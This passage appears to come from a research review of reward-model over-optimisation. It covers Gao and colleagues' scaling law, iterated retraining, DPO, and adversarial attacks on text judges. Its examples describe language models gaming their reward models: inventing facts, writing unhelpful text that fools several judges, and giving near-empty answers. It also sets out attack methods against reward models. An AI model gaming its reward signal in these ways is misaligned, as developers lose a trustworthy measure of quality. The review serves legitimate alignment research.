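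For best-of-$n$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, where the true reward is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 candidates. The true reward is 1.18 with 96 candidates and 1.22 with 10,000, which is past the peak. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates. Under this law, the true reward falls slowly past the peak as candidates are added, because $d$ grows so slowly with their number.

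Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because its slope there would be infinite.

Before the peak, further optimisation raises the true reward even though the reward model has exploitable errors. A developer who stops in time can therefore get a better system from a judge that isn't robust. The score being optimised keeps rising after the peak, so developers need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, to know when to stop.

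Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting model. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also warned that the law might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

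### How many corrections are enough?

The law gives a rough answer to the dispute about retraining. Suppose developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.4$ and $d=10$, one round gives a reward of 0.8, two rounds give 3.6 and four give 6.3. Over a fixed total distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further correction adds less. But if each round covers the same short distance, the total gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which supports the critic's view.

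Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining over four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward narrowed with each round, and the true reward rose. But gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on data from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest data.

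The FAR AI researchers had suggested returning the main system to an earlier version whenever the helper is corrected. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original model in every round was indeed the most reliable choice. When they continued from the latest model, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model, so a correction can come too late. However, each round was long enough to cause over-optimisation, so the experiment doesn't test many short rounds. The language models were also very small by current standards.

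Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, varied how often training checked the reward model. In a random share of cases, they replaced its score with the true reward and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the answer by too much. They reduced the penalty in proportion as checks became more frequent. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time without checks, 67.2% with large penalties and checks on 2% of answers, and 71.4% with small penalties and checks on 20%. Rare, large penalties made training erratic, which may explain part of the difference. Adv-GRPO also corrects its reward model during training, but without human labels.

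### What later work changed

One participant in the 2023 discussion thought direct preference optimisation (DPO) would avoid the problem, because it trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. A FAR AI researcher suspected the exploitation would merely become implicit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports this suspicion, as over-optimisation still occurred with DPO-like methods. The study used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

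Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The data contain no information about any others, so an optimiser can at most choose the best relevant response among those compared.

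With $p=0.01$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit from $3.3\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$ and the KL divergence worth allowing from 5.3 to 9.9. Optimising beyond that divergence does not raise the limit further and risks exploiting errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. However, the theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, whereas a real reward model can use similar responses to learn something about unseen ones.

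True reward can level off after its peak instead of collapsing. It did so in Wang and colleagues' experiments, even though between 41% and 66% of the rise in the reward model's score had no matching rise in true reward. They attribute this to the KL penalty, and true reward declined slightly more in a run with a weaker penalty. More training data also reduced the exploitation. When they selected the best of 64 answers, the unmatched share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

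The language models learned different behaviours depending on the reward model. In at least 97% of test questions, those trained against one reward model invented details about things that don't exist. Those trained against another left most factual questions unanswered. Like the saturated colours that image generators learn, these behaviours reflect biases in what the reward model favours. A test with small perturbations would probably not have revealed these biases.

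### From image classifiers to language-model judges

The image results only partly carry over to judges of text, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts in the direction of a gradient. Searching over whole outputs can still find serious errors that small changes seldom expose. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that established attacks, which swap in synonyms or change the style, seldom made a reward model prefer a clearly worse answer. They had far more success when they trained a language model to write answers that one reward model rated highly and another rated poorly. Human reviewers confirmed that 79% to 100% of the sampled attacks worked, depending on which of three leading reward models was the target.

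These attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, whereas adversarial images often transfer between classifiers. A second text judge is therefore a more useful check than a second image classifier, at least until someone optimises against both judges. But Wang and colleagues found less benefit from combining reward models than the title of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) suggests. When they used the lower of two models' scores as the reward, judges liked the resulting answers less than those from training on a single model.

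Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy less in text judges than in image classifiers. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data and retrained the reward model, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked. Language models could then train on the reward model for two to three times as many steps before their answers got worse. Accuracy on a standard test rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, but the procedure took three times the usual computation. The result is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers retested with the same kind of attack, which can't find errors that both reward models share.

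Judges that write out their reasoning can be exploited too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models against judges of several sizes. The models eventually exploited every judge that gave a score without reasoning. A KL penalty didn't prevent this, and larger judges only delayed it. Models trained against reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from a much stronger gold judge, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that one model had learned to produce unhelpful text that was rated highly by its own judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark.

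That finding also exposes a weakness in the method behind the over-optimisation law. If the gold model can be fooled too, its score may keep rising after real quality has stopped improving, and the measured peak will come too late or not appear at all. Nichol and colleagues encountered a similar problem in 2021, when a second CLIP model scored CLIP-guided images too highly even though people liked them less.

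Accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how well a judge will work in training. In Liu and colleagues' study, a judge without reasoning and a smaller one with reasoning agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on existing answers, but training with them led to very different behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that reason first did better on fixed tests but usually worse as training signals, although larger judges did give better results. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an extreme failure in which a model in training ended up giving nearly empty answers because its judge kept accepting them.

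Language models that judge images have exploitable preferences, like those that judge text, and are vulnerable to small pixel changes, like image classifiers.
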